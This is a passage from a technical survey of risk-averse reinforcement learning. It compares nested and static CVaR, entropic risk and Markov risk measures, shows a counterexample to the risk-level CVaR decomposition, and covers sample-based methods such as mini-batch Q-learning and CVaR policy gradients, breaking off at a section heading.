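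A risk measure can itself be time-consistent. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2025) defines this property for costs. For rewards, it means that if two plans give the same reward now, and the first scores at least as high as the second in every situation that could come next, then the first also scores at least as high now. Static CVaR breaks this rule in the coin example, because the gamble ties with the sure 10 in L and beats it in G, yet scores lower before the toss.

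Andrzej Ruszczyński, an operations researcher at Rutgers University, proved that a time-consistent measure must have the nested form if it also gives zero to a stream of zero rewards, never falls when rewards rise, and counts the present reward at face value. The one-step measures inside it can still differ from one another. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) shows that, under a technical assumption, one can construct a nested measure for which a given policy is time-consistent. In the coin example, a nested CVaR with level 0.75 at the toss, 0.5 in G and 1 in L reproduces the static values of 3.33 and 1.67. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) describes static CVaR as a nested CVaR whose level can change with the step and with what has happened so far.

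Entropic risk avoids the conflict when there is no discounting. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the expected value can be taken one step at a time, and static and nested risk are equal. The coin example, which has no discounting, shows that they are not always equal for CVaR, although Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz remark that the two approaches are equivalent without discounting for their whole family of measures.

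With discounting, even entropic risk can be inconsistent. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz use a 1976 example in which someone chooses between two gambles at every second step. The riskier gamble pays 0 or 4 with equal chance, and the safer one pays 1 with probability 0.9 or 5 with probability 0.1. With a discount factor of 1/2 and $\beta = 1$, the safer gamble is always the best choice under nested entropic risk. The best static plan is to take the safer gamble once and the riskier one ever after, because later payoffs enter the total at a quarter of their size or less, and entropic risk is closer to risk-neutral for small gambles. But if the decision-maker solves the problem again at the second choice, the payoffs there count at full size and the safer gamble is again the better choice, so someone who replans at every choice never takes the riskier gamble.

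### Markov risk measures

A nested measure could in principle depend on the entire history, which would make it as hard to compute as a general static one. In 2010 Ruszczyński introduced *Markov risk measures*, in which the risk of the future depends only on the current state when the policy does too. The Bellman equation then needs just one change, a risk measure in place of the expected value of the next state:

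$$V_t(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \sigma\big(s, P(\cdot|s,a), V_{t+1}\big) \Big\}$$

The function $\sigma$, called the *transition risk mapping*, takes the probabilities and values of the next states and returns one number. If $\sigma$ is the expected value, the equation is the ordinary Bellman equation. Another choice for $\sigma$ is the CVaR of the next state's value.

To solve the equation, one starts at the last step and works backwards, as in an ordinary MDP. There is an optimal policy that uses only the current state and the step number. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) proves that with an infinite horizon, the current state is enough. Some undiscounted problems, such as a patient's wait for an organ, have no fixed end but eventually stop. In *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models*, Çavuş and Ruszczyński (2012) derive conditions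 under which the total risk of such a problem is finite, and apply their method to organ transplants.

The link between CVaR and robustness also holds at each step, so nested CVaR is the value of a robust MDP in which, at every step, the true probability of each next state could be up to $1/\alpha$ times its probability in the model.

### The dispute over nested risk

*Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) gives two reasons for using nested risk. The optimal plan remains optimal as information arrives, and a dynamic programming equation exists, which static risk in general lacks. The second reason is weaker now that algorithms for static risk avoid the problem by adding information about the past to the state. The first matters most for a controller that replans. If it optimizes static CVaR at the same level each time, it may follow a sequence of actions that no single plan would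 have included. A controller that computes its policy once and then follows it avoids this problem, because it takes the sure 10 in G as planned instead of switching to the gamble.

The main objection to nested risk is that caution compounds across steps. Suppose a trip ends in an accident only if the brakes, the emergency brake and the crash barrier fail one after another, each with probability 0.1. The chance of an accident is one in a thousand, and the return is −40 for an accident and 12 otherwise. Static CVaR at 0.1 is 11.48. Nested CVaR is calculated backward from the barrier. The barrier fails one time in ten, so the worst tenth of outcomes at that point are all accidents, and the value is −40. The emergency brake also fails one time in ten, and its failure leads to that state, so the value before it is −40 too. The same is true of the brakes. Nested CVaR therefore gives the trip the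 same value as a certain accident, and an agent maximizing it would not make the trip. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* gives a similar example, in which an agent using nested CVaR at 0.1 accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5.

If the vehicle instead learned the outcome of all three failures at once, there would be only one step and nested CVaR would be 11.48, even though the road, the accident probability and the returns would be the same. Nested risk thus depends on how finely a model divides time and on when information arrives, which engineers usually decide for reasons unrelated to safety.

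Nested CVaR is hard to explain to an operator because it is an average over the worst tenth of values that are themselves averages over the worst tenth of later values, and nobody observes those values. By contrast, an operator can check the average return on the worst tenth of trips against a record of trips. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) also finds nested risk harder to interpret than static risk, and warns that it can be much more conservative. The robust reading gives nested CVaR a clearer meaning, but that meaning concerns errors in the model rather than bad trips.

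Static risk can be more cautious than nested risk. In the coin example, the gamble is worth 1.67 under static CVaR and 3.56 under nested CVaR. Static CVaR can put all of G's weight on the payoff of 5, which doubles that payoff's probability within G, while nested CVaR at 0.75 can raise it by a factor of at most 4/3. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, 2011) works out when one kind of measure is always at least as cautious as the other. It shows that checking this is NP-hard in general, but reports efficient algorithms for some cases, including CVaR.

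An operator who has to approve a policy for whole trips should therefore ask for static risk. Nested risk is better for a controller that will replan, or for someone mainly worried that the transition probabilities are wrong at every step.

### Learning nested risk from samples

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. After each observed transition, it corrects the estimate using the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. This works because the average of many such observations is the expected value that the Bellman equation requires. Most transition risk mappings are not averages, so the method fails for them. For example, the CVaR of a single observed return is that return, and averaging it over many trips on the new road gives the mean, 9.4, instead of the CVaR, −14.

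CVaR has a way round this, as Ruszczyński and Zhang point out. If the agent chooses the threshold $z$ in the CVaR formula along with its action, the quantity to learn becomes an ordinary average again. Their own proposal covers other measures and uses *mini-batches*. At each step, the learner draws $N$ independent samples of the next state, applies a risk measure to that small batch, and averages the results over many batches. The average is itself a coherent measure. With the worst case as the starting measure, it is the expected value of the lowest of $N$ draws:

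$$\sigma^{(N)} = E\big[\min(V(Y_1), \dots, V(Y_N))\big]$$

Here $Y_1, \dots, Y_N$ are the sampled next states. Patel and Ruszczyński (2026), in *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning*, show that for $N = 2$ this equals the mean minus half the average difference between two draws, a measure economists have used for decades. The measure becomes more cautious as the batch size $N$ grows, and approaches the worst case.

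Setting $N = 2$ is only mildly cautious, since no outcome can be weighted by more than twice its probability, compared with ten times for CVaR at 0.1. On the two roads, the candidate scores 6.93 and the baseline 6.4 at $N = 2$, so the road with the accidents still ranks higher. At $N = 3$ the baseline ranks higher, with 5.12 against the candidate's 4.58.

Large problems have too many states for a table of values. Ruszczyński and Zhang therefore assume that the risk of each state and action is a weighted mixture of a few unknown basic risk measures, or *patterns*, with weights given by known features of the state and action. The learner only has to estimate one coefficient per feature at each stage. After each episode, it fits these coefficients by regression, working backwards through the stages, and treats rarely tried actions as better than their estimates so that it explores them.

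Ruszczyński and Zhang prove a bound on the method's *regret*, its total shortfall against the optimal policy over $K$ episodes. The bound grows with $\sqrt{K}$, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks toward zero. But it also contains the factor $1 + N + \dots + N^{H-1}$, where $H$ is the number of stages. For eight stages, this factor is 8 with $N = 1$ and 255 with $N = 2$. For twenty stages, it is 20 with $N = 1$ and more than a million with $N = 2$. Each step can multiply the weight of a bad outcome by $N$, and this compounds over the stages as before. A known lower bound for entropic risk shows that exponential growth with the horizon is unavoidable in general.

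In their first experiment, eight jobs of random value arrive one at a time, and the learner assigns each to one of the remaining workers. With $N = 2$, risk aversion lowered the average reward from 2.449 to 2.432 and the standard deviation from 0.608 to 0.585. In the second, the learner repeatedly divides three units of capital among five options with unknown payoffs. Over eight stages, risk aversion lowered the mean by 0.4% and the standard deviation by 2.8%. Over four stages, the risk-averse learner sometimes had the higher mean as well. Ruszczyński and Zhang suspect this is because their feature-based model is crude and risk aversion makes the learner less sensitive to the model's errors.

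Patel and Ruszczyński combined mini-batches with a neural network to control a simulated underwater robot. The robot collects information of random value at some points on a grid and delivers it at others, and it may be destroyed at any step. A network that chose every movement failed to learn a workable policy, so they had the network choose only whether to head for the nearest collection point or the nearest delivery point, and used a shortest-path algorithm to plan the route. After 8,000 training episodes, they tested the policies in 300 new environments on a larger grid. The upper semideviation in the table is the average amount by which the loss exceeds its mean, where the excess counts as zero if the loss is below the mean.

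| Chance of destruction per step | Mean reward, N = 1 | Mean reward, N = 2 | Upper semideviation, N = 1 | Upper semideviation, N = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 229.29 | 219.99 | 742.44 | 719.13 |
| 0.05 | 127.18 | 129.41 | 211.12 | 186.22 |
| 0.10 | 38.03 | 51.65 | 122.26 | 111.70 |

The risk-averse policy gives up some reward for a slightly smaller semideviation in tests without destruction, but does better on both measures in tests with it. Patel and Ruszczyński explain this by the link between risk and robustness. In training, they approximated destruction only through the discount factor, so the tests that included it departed from the model that the policies had learned on.

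The explanation is plausible, but the gains in mean reward may be partly luck. If the reported semideviations of 112 to 122 are correct, each mean over 300 environments has a standard error of at least 13, about as large as the gain of 13.6 in the last row. Testing both policies in the same environments would reduce that noise by an unknown amount. Patel and Ruszczyński also have no proof that their method converges.

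Both mini-batch methods need several independent next states from the same state and action. A simulator can supply them, but a real vehicle reaches only one next state each time it acts, and logs of past trips rarely contain the same state and action twice. The learned policy therefore depends on how well the simulator represents rare failures.

### Agents that never stop

Some systems have no natural episodes. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, consider an agent that runs indefinitely and whose environment or risk tolerance may change. They require that the agent can compute its risk from finite memory and that new observations always continue to influence its assessments and behavior. A static risk measure ignores everything after its end date if it has one, and needs unlimited memory if it doesn't.

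Their argument against nested measures is weaker because it relies on too strong a definition of time consistency. The formal definition rules out a reversal in which of two options looks riskier only if that reversal would happen whatever the agent learned next. They take it to rule out any reversal caused by new information. Expected value is time-consistent, yet a driver who uses it can still change route on hearing of a traffic jam.

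Rojas and Lee propose *ergodic risk measures*, which do not enforce time consistency and which an agent can compute accurately from a recent, finite stretch of experience. Their main example is the long-run average of the CVaR of each step's reward:

$$\lim_{h \to \infty} \frac{1}{h} \sum_{n=1}^{h} \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R_n)$$

One approach to optimizing long-run CVaR assumes that, while the environment stays the same, the long-run result does not depend on where the agent started. For a fixed threshold, the CVaR formula turns each reward into a modified reward, so the objective becomes an ordinary long-run average. Some policy that uses only the current state is then optimal.

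Rojas and Lee tested the objective on a problem with two states. Rewards in the red state are close to −0.7. In the blue state they are close to −1.0 or −0.2 with equal chance, so the mean is better but the bad outcomes are worse. With $\alpha$ at 0.9, the agent learned to stay in the blue state. When they lowered $\alpha$ to 0.1 after 50,000 steps, it moved to the red state. In a second test they kept $\alpha$ at 0.25 and changed the rewards twice, and the agent found the better state each time. In both tests the agent explored by acting at random a tenth of the time, which would be unacceptable in most safety-critical systems.

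The objective is easy to explain, but it measures only the risk of single steps. A power plant that fails for one hour in every hundred has the same distribution of hourly rewards as one that fails for a hundred consecutive hours in every ten thousand. Both get the same score, although the second could leave a hospital without power for more than four days.

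## Computing a risk-averse policy from a known model

When every transition probability and reward is known, the ordinary Bellman equation finds the policy with the best average return. It doesn't generally find the policy with the best static risk, because for most risk measures the current state doesn't contain enough information to choose the next action. The usual remedy is to expand the state with information such as the step number, the reward collected so far or a risk level. Adding a risk level takes little computation, but for CVaR it can produce a bad policy and a risk estimate that is too favorable. Many researchers believed for eight years that this method gave the best policy for CVaR.

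### Exponential utility

Entropic risk is the easiest measure to optimize over a whole episode, and Howard and Matheson showed how in 1972. For positive $\beta$, maximizing the entropic risk of the return $G$ is the same as minimizing $E[e^{-\beta G}]$. Without discounting, $G$ is a sum of rewards, so the exponential is a product:

$$e^{-\beta(R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_T)} = e^{-\beta R_1}\, e^{-\beta R_2} \cdots e^{-\beta R_T}$$

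After the first move, the first factor is a known positive number. It multiplies the expected value of every possible continuation equally, so it cannot change which continuation is best, and the agent can forget what it has already collected. Assume that the reward $r(s,a,s')$ is fixed once the move is known, and let $W_t(s)$ be the smallest achievable expected value of the remaining product, with $W_T(s) = 1$ at the end. Then

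$$W_t(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, e^{-\beta r(s,a,s')}\, W_{t+1}(s')$$

This is the *multiplicative Bellman equation*, in which each reward multiplies the value of what follows instead of adding to it. Setting $V_t(s) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log W_t(s)$ turns the result back into units of return:

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \Big\{ -\frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, e^{-\beta [r(s,a,s') + V_{t+1}(s')]} \Big\}$$

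The earlier trip with three safeguards illustrates the recursion. The brakes, emergency brake and crash barrier each fail with probability 0.1, and the return is −40 if all three fail and 12 otherwise. At $\beta = 0.1$, $W$ is 54.6 after an accident and 0.301 after a safe trip. Just before the barrier is tested, $W$ is 0.9 × 0.301 + 0.1 × 54.6 = 5.73. The same calculation gives 0.844 before the emergency brake and 0.355 before the brakes, so the entropic risk of the trip is 10.34. Calculating the risk in one step, with an accident probability of 0.001, gives the same value.

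The optimal policy needs no randomness, as *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) notes in its review of the method. It is also time-consistent, which *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) calls an advantage over most other risk measures.

Discounting complicates the recursion. The return is now $R_1 + \gamma G'$, where $G'$ is the return from the next step on, so $e^{-\beta G} = e^{-\beta R_1} e^{-(\beta\gamma) G'}$. The later return appears with $\beta\gamma$ in place of $\beta$, and the return one step after that with $\beta\gamma^2$. If $V(s,\beta)$ is the best entropic risk from state $s$, the equation becomes

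$$V(s,\beta) = \max_a \Big\{ -\frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, e^{-\beta [r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s',\,\beta\gamma)]} \Big\}$$

The best action can therefore depend on the step number even when the horizon is infinite. This is why the plan in the 1976 repeated-gambles example switches after the first choice. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz calculate that the safer gamble is better only while $\beta$ times the discount weight exceeds about 0.456, and by the second choice this product has fallen from 1 to 1/4. Jaquette, who devised the example, also proved that with finitely many states the optimal policy eventually stops changing. One can thus approximate it by using a risk-neutral policy far in the future, where $\beta\gamma^t$ is tiny, and working backwards from there.

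The shrinking $\beta$ is a problem for safety because it makes a discounting agent cautious about risk in the near future but almost indifferent to it later on. With $\beta = 0.1$, an immediate loss of 40 contributes a factor of 54.6. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the same loss fifty steps away contributes a factor of 1.02, which is nearly what a risk-neutral calculation would give it.

### Tracking the reward collected so far

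For CVaR, Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott (2011) added the reward collected so far to the state. Their method starts from the threshold formula. The policy $\pi$ affects only the expected shortfall in that formula, so the search for a threshold can go on the outside:

$$\max_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_z \Big\{ z - \frac{1}{\alpha} \min_\pi E\big[(z - G)^+\big] \Big\}$$

For a fixed threshold $z$, the inner problem is to minimize an ordinary expected value. The agent only has to keep track of $y$, the threshold minus the reward collected so far. Without discounting, the steps are:

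1. At the end of the episode, set $W_T(s,y) = \max(y, 0)$ for every state and every $y$.
2. Work backwards with $W_t(s,y) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, W_{t+1}(s', y - r(s,a,s'))$.
3. At the starting state $s_0$, find the $z$ with the highest value of $z - W_0(s_0,z)/\alpha$.
4. Run the policy from $y = z$, subtracting each reward as it arrives.

In the earlier example, the coin leads to L, which yields 0, or to G, where the agent chooses between a sure 10 and a gamble on 5 or 22. With a threshold of 10, the sure 10 leaves no shortfall in G, while the gamble leaves 2.5 on average. Taking the sure 10 leaves only the shortfall of 10 in L, so the expected shortfall is 5, and at $\alpha = 0.75$ the value is 10 − 5/0.75 = 3.33. With a threshold of 22, the gamble has the smaller shortfall in G, but the value is only 1.67. The method therefore chooses the threshold of 10. An agent that reaches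 G with 10 still to collect takes the sure 10 as planned, so the extra state variable removes the conflict between the plan and the later decision.

The drawback is the size of the table. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 10 and an episode has 100 steps, the total can take 1,001 values, so the table needs about a thousand entries for every state at every step. If rewards can be any decimal number, the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the horizon, so in practice one has to round the rewards. Rounding each reward by at most 0.05 changes both the total of 100 rewards and its CVaR by at most 5.

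The search over $z$ also needs care because the objective can have several peaks. At $\alpha = 0.8$, the coin example has a peak of 3.75 at a threshold of 10 and a lower peak of 2.94 at 22. A search that starts at a high threshold and climbs to the nearest peak would wrongly choose the gamble. Because $\alpha$ appears only in step 3, one table covering all thresholds gives the best policy for every $\alpha$.

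Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz extend the method to all optimized certainty equivalents and to infinite horizons with discounting. The state then also includes the current discount weight. Running the calculation once from a lower bound and once from an upper bound gives two sequences that converge to the true value, and the gap between them limits how large the remaining error can be.

### Tracking a risk level instead

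Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proposed adding a smaller quantity to the state. They worked with costs, but the method is the same for returns. It uses the reweighting form of CVaR, in which the probability of an episode can grow by a factor of at most $1/\alpha$. If the first transition already multiplies the probability of reaching $s'$ by $\xi(s')$, then what follows can grow only by a further factor of $1/(\alpha\xi(s'))$. That is the limit for CVaR at level $\alpha\xi(s')$, so for a fixed policy

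$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \min_\xi \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, \xi(s')\, \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\xi(s')}(G \mid s')$$

where the new probabilities $P(s'|s,a)\,\xi(s')$ add up to 1 and each $\xi(s')$ is at most $1/\alpha$. Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler had proved this *risk-level decomposition*. Chow and colleagues interpret the factor $1/\alpha$ as an error budget for the whole trip, so that, unlike in nested CVaR, the worst cannot happen at every step.

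To find a policy, Chow and colleagues added the current level $y$ to the state and a maximum over actions to each step:

$$V(s,y) = \max_a \min_\xi \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\xi(s')\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s', y\xi(s'))\,\big]$$

A risk level always lies between 0 and 1, whatever the size of the rewards, so an algorithm can use a small grid of levels and interpolate between them. Chow and colleagues offered proofs that the error disappears as the grid becomes finer, and that one run gives the optimal policy for every starting level. They believed this was the first algorithm to find globally optimal CVaR policies in nontrivial problems.

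They tested it on a simulated vehicle crossing a grid of 3,312 states and 80 obstacles. Each move cost 1 and had a 5% chance of going in a random direction, and hitting an obstacle cost 40 and ended the trip. With 21 risk levels, the computation took about two hours. They then shifted some obstacles at random to simulate map errors. In 400 trips on the altered maps, the risk-neutral policy failed more than 120 times and the policy for $\alpha = 0.11$ failed 5 times. The average cost of a successful trip was only slightly higher for the $\alpha = 0.11$ policy, at 18.9 compared with 18.1.

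### The counterexample

Hau and colleagues disproved the optimality claims with a single-decision example. The episode starts in $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability. In $s_2$ the only action gives a reward of 10. In $s_1$ the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that yields −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The level $\alpha$ is 0.5.

If the policy takes the sure 0, the worst half of episodes all return 0, so CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half is the 20% of episodes that return −50 and another 30% that return 10, so CVaR is (0.2 × −50 + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. A policy that randomizes does no better, so the best achievable CVaR is 0, but the risk-level method gives 4.

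The minimization over $\xi$ can change the probability of $s_1$ from 1/2 to any value between 0 and 1. The table lists the value of each action at four of these probabilities. The last row gives the minimum over all of them.

| Reweighted probability of $s_1$ | Gamble | Sure 0 | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
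| Minimum | −14 | 0 | 4 |

A real policy must choose one action in $s_1$, so its CVaR is the minimum of one column, and the best policy has the higher minimum, which is 0. The risk-level method instead takes the higher value in each row, then the minimum of those values, which is 4. It replaces a maximum of minimums with a minimum of maximums, which is never lower and can be higher.

The swap in effect lets the agent see the new probabilities before it acts. If the minimization puts all the weight on $s_1$ to make the sure 0 look bad, the agent switches to the gamble. If the weight is 0.4, which is worst for the gamble, the agent switches back. But the weights are only a way of calculating an average over bad episodes. The agent never observes them, so its policy cannot react to them. A finer grid of risk levels does not help because the grid does not cause the error.

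For a fixed policy there is only one column, so there is no maximum to misplace. The calculation splits the minimization into two parts. One part chooses the total weight of each next state, and the other distributes that weight among the outcomes that follow it. Once the total weights are set, the limits on the outcomes in one state do not involve the outcomes in another, so the two-part minimum equals the original one. For the gamble, this calculation gives the correct value of −14. Hau and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers missed the error because the method works for evaluating a fixed policy.

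### VaR and entropic value at risk

VaR avoids the problem because its decomposition contains a maximum where CVaR's has a minimum. To check whether the return misses a target with probability at most $\alpha$, one can divide this allowance among the next states, giving state $s$ a chance $\lambda_s$ of missing it:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_{\lambda} \min_s \mathrm{VaR}_{\lambda_s}(G \mid s) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_s p_s \lambda_s \le \alpha,\ \ 0 \le \lambda_s \le 1$$

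where $p_s$ is the probability of reaching $s$. The best policy maximizes this quantity, and two maximizations can trade places without changing the result. Each state can then choose its own best action for the allowance it receives.

In Hau and colleagues' example with $\alpha = 0.3$, one can allow a 40% chance of missing the target in $s_1$ and a 20% chance in $s_2$, which averages to 30%. At these levels, the gamble in $s_1$ has a VaR of 100 and $s_2$ has a VaR of 10, so the policy that gambles reaches a target of 10. This is correct because only a fifth of its episodes return less than 10. Taking the sure 0 would give a VaR of 0. Hau and colleagues prove that the method works for any finite horizon. It is exact and takes little compute, but VaR still does not measure how bad the worst episodes are.

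The decomposition that Ni and Lai proposed for EVaR in 2022 fails even when there are no actions to choose between. Hau and colleagues give the example of an episode that pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, at $\alpha = 0.75$. Ni and Lai's formula reuses CVaR's rule for updating the level, which limits the probability of the bad outcome to 0.5/0.75, or 2/3, and gives a value of 1/3. But EVaR limits only the total KL divergence and has no separate cap on each outcome. The limit of $-\log 0.75$ allows the bad outcome a probability of about 0.86, so the true EVaR is about 0.14.

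The correct decomposition treats the divergence as a budget for the whole episode. The divergence of an episode equals that of the first transition plus the average divergence of what follows. Hau and colleagues therefore let each next state have its own level $\zeta_s$ and limit the total:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(G) = \inf_{\xi,\,\zeta} \sum_s \xi_s\, \mathrm{EVaR}_{\zeta_s}(G \mid s) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_s \xi_s \Big( \log\frac{\xi_s}{p_s} - \log \zeta_s \Big) \le -\log\alpha$$

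Here the $\xi_s$ are the new probabilities of the next states, and each $\zeta_s$ is between 0 and 1. This formula evaluates a fixed policy correctly, but it still contains a minimum, so using it to choose actions brings back the error that affects CVaR.

A simpler way to optimize EVaR uses its other formula, the maximum over $\beta$ of the entropic risk plus $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\alpha$. The maximizations over policies and over $\beta$ can be done in either order, so one can solve the exponential-utility problem for many values of $\beta$ and keep the best result.

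### When the policy itself is wrong

In the first counterexample, the gamble and the sure 0 tie at the weight where the risk-level method finds its minimum, so the method may still choose the right action. In Hau and colleagues' second example, the method chooses the wrong action. The episode again starts in $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability, and $s_2$ pays 200. In $s_1$ the agent can choose a sure 0, a small gamble that pays −100 or 400 with equal probability, or a large gamble that pays −600 with probability 1/4 and 600 with probability 3/4.

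| Action in $s_1$ | CVaR at 0.25 | CVaR at 0.5 | CVaR at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 0 | 0 | 0 | 66.7 |
| Small gamble | −100 | 50 | 100 |
| Large gamble | −200 | 0 | 133.3 |

The small gamble is the best choice for starting levels between 0.375 and 0.6875, but the risk-level method never selects it. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the method gives a value of 100 and selects one of the other two actions, whose true CVaR is 0. Increasing the size of the large gamble can make the loss from the wrong choice arbitrarily large. Hau and colleagues also show that such errors can occur at any $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1.

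Mathieu Godbout and Audrey Durand, in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, traced the failure to how the method evaluates its own policies. The method produces a *risk-dependent policy*, which chooses an action based on the state and the current risk level. In this example, the policy takes the sure 0 in $s_1$ if the level is at most 0.5 and the large gamble if it is higher. When the level starts at $\alpha = 0.5$, the minimization leaves the probabilities and the level unchanged, so the agent takes the sure 0, and the value is the average of 0 and 200.

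When the policy is run, the agent takes the sure 0 every time it reaches $s_1$. The episodes that start in $s_1$ are the worst half, so the true CVaR is 0. To find this value, the calculation would have to put all the weight on $s_1$ with the agent taking the sure 0 there. But putting all the weight on $s_1$ raises the level there to 1, where the policy switches to the large gamble, so the calculation never includes that case.

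Godbout and Durand turn this into a general test of whether the method's value is correct. It is correct if and only if, for some set of worst-case episode weights that give the policy's true CVaR, every point in every episode can be assigned a risk level that meets three conditions. The level at the end of an episode must equal $\alpha$ times the episode's weight. The levels of the next states, averaged with their original probabilities, must equal the current level. At each assigned level, the policy must prescribe the action that the agent actually took. If no such assignment exists, the value is too high. A policy that ignores the risk level always meets the third condition, which is another way to see why the method evaluates such a policy correctly.

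For some risk-dependent policies, the calculated value also matches the true CVaR. For example, a policy that takes the small gamble at risk levels of 0.5 and above, and the sure 0 at lower levels, has a calculated value and true CVaR of 50, which is the best possible CVaR. But the risk-level method picks the policy with the highest calculated value, so it rejects this policy in favor of one whose calculated value of 100 overstates its true CVaR.

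Fixing the evaluation would still not produce the promised policy for every starting level, as Godbout and Durand prove with the same example. The best policies for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach $s_1$ with a current level of 0.5, but there the first must take the sure 0, the second the small gamble and the third the large one. A rule that depends only on the state and the level must choose the same action in all three cases, so it is wrong for at least two of them. The method that tracks collected reward avoids this conflict because the best thresholds are 0, 200 and 600, and the agent reaches $s_1$ with a different amount still to collect in each case.

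Godbout and Durand advise training a separate policy for each risk level that matters. They still see practical value in a state variable that stays between 0 and 1, and hope that someone will find an exact method for a single starting level. It is not known whether every policy has a risk-dependent version that the method evaluates correctly. There is also no general way to detect an error without computing the worst-case weights on whole episodes, which the method was supposed to avoid.

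### Systems built on the risk-level method

Hau and colleagues say their result refutes claimed or assumed optimality in at least five later papers, including an extension to MDPs with unknown transition probabilities. They also name a motion planner for automated vehicles among the affected applications. The counterexamples prove that such a system can choose badly, but not that this planner did. How often the error occurs in realistic problems is an open question.

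An operator with a policy from one of these systems should disregard the CVaR that came with it, because any error from the swap makes the policy look safer than it is. The operator can instead estimate the CVaR by simulating the policy in the known model exactly as it would run, including its updates of the risk level, and averaging the worst fraction $\alpha$ of returns. In the vehicle experiment by Chow and colleagues, the counts of 5 failures against more than 120 came from simulated trips, not from the faulty equation. They are therefore good evidence that the cautious policy was safer on those maps, but not that it was the best policy for its risk level.

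Simulation cannot show whether a better policy exists, so an operator who needs to know must use a method whose optimality proof still holds. Hau and colleagues confirm that methods that track collected reward, including Bäuerle and Ott's and several later algorithms, are unaffected because they use the threshold formula and never swap a maximum with a minimum. The risk-level method for VaR is also sound after a small correction to a 2022 version by Li, Zhong and Brandeau. VaR is a quantile, and a quantile can have more than one valid value. For example, any number from 0 to 1 is a median of a fair coin that pays 0 or 1. Li, Zhong and Brandeau intended to maximize the lowest valid value, but their equations compute the highest.

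An exact answer for CVaR still requires the larger table. If that table is too big, it is better to round the rewards more coarsely than to track a risk level, because the rounding error has a known limit.

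## Learning a risk-averse policy from samples

Exact methods need every transition probability, but a learner often has only sampled episodes from a simulator, a live system or a log. The mini-batch methods described earlier learn nested risk from such samples. For static CVaR, the most common approach is a *policy gradient*. The policy $\pi_\theta$ has parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network, and the learner repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that raises the objective.

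### The CVaR policy gradient

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, worked out this direction for CVaR. A short derivation starts from the threshold formula, which maximizes $z - E_\theta[(z - G)^+]/\alpha$ over the threshold $z$. Changing $\theta$ slightly changes the distribution of returns and may also move the best threshold. The second effect can be ignored, because $z$ is already at its best value and a small shift makes no first-order difference. So hold $z$ at the VaR, $q$, and differentiate the expected shortfall. The probability of an episode is a product of transition probabilities and action probabilities, and the gradient of its logarithm is a sum. The transition terms do not depend on $\theta$, so they drop out:

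$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \frac{1}{\alpha} E_\theta\Big[ \mathbf{1}\{G \le q\}\,(G - q) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t) \Big]$$

The learner therefore doesn't need the transition probabilities. It runs $N$ episodes, estimates $q$ by the batch quantile $\hat q$, and replaces the expected value with an average over the batch. Since $G - q$ is never positive in the tail, each update makes the actions in tail episodes less likely, in proportion to how far the return fell below the VaR.

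Suppose a policy for the two-road problem takes the new road with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and $\theta$ starts at 0, so each road is equally likely. In a batch of twenty trips, ten vehicles take each road. One vehicle has an accident and returns −40, two arrive late and return 0, and the rest return 10 or 12. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the estimated VaR is 0, so the late arrivals contribute nothing. The accident contributes $-40 \times 0.5$, where 0.5 is the derivative of the log-probability of choosing the new road. Dividing by $\alpha N = 2$ gives a gradient of −10. With a step size of 0.01, $\theta$ falls to −0.1 and the probability of taking the new road falls from 50% to 47.5%.

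One trip out of twenty determined this update. The true gradient is −5, because a batch contains 0.5 accidents on average. About 60% of batches contain no accident, and their gradient estimate is almost always zero. The exception is a batch in which exactly one vehicle arrived late, where the estimate points toward the new road.

Estimating the VaR from the same batch also biases the gradient. With a constant batch size this bias would never disappear, so *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) uses larger batches as training goes on. The choice of policy is a second limitation, because the best policy for static CVaR may depend on the reward collected so far, while Tamar and colleagues used policies that depended only on the current state. They report sensible results, but such a policy may fall short of the optimum no matter how many episodes it is trained on.

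### Discarded episodes and hidden successes

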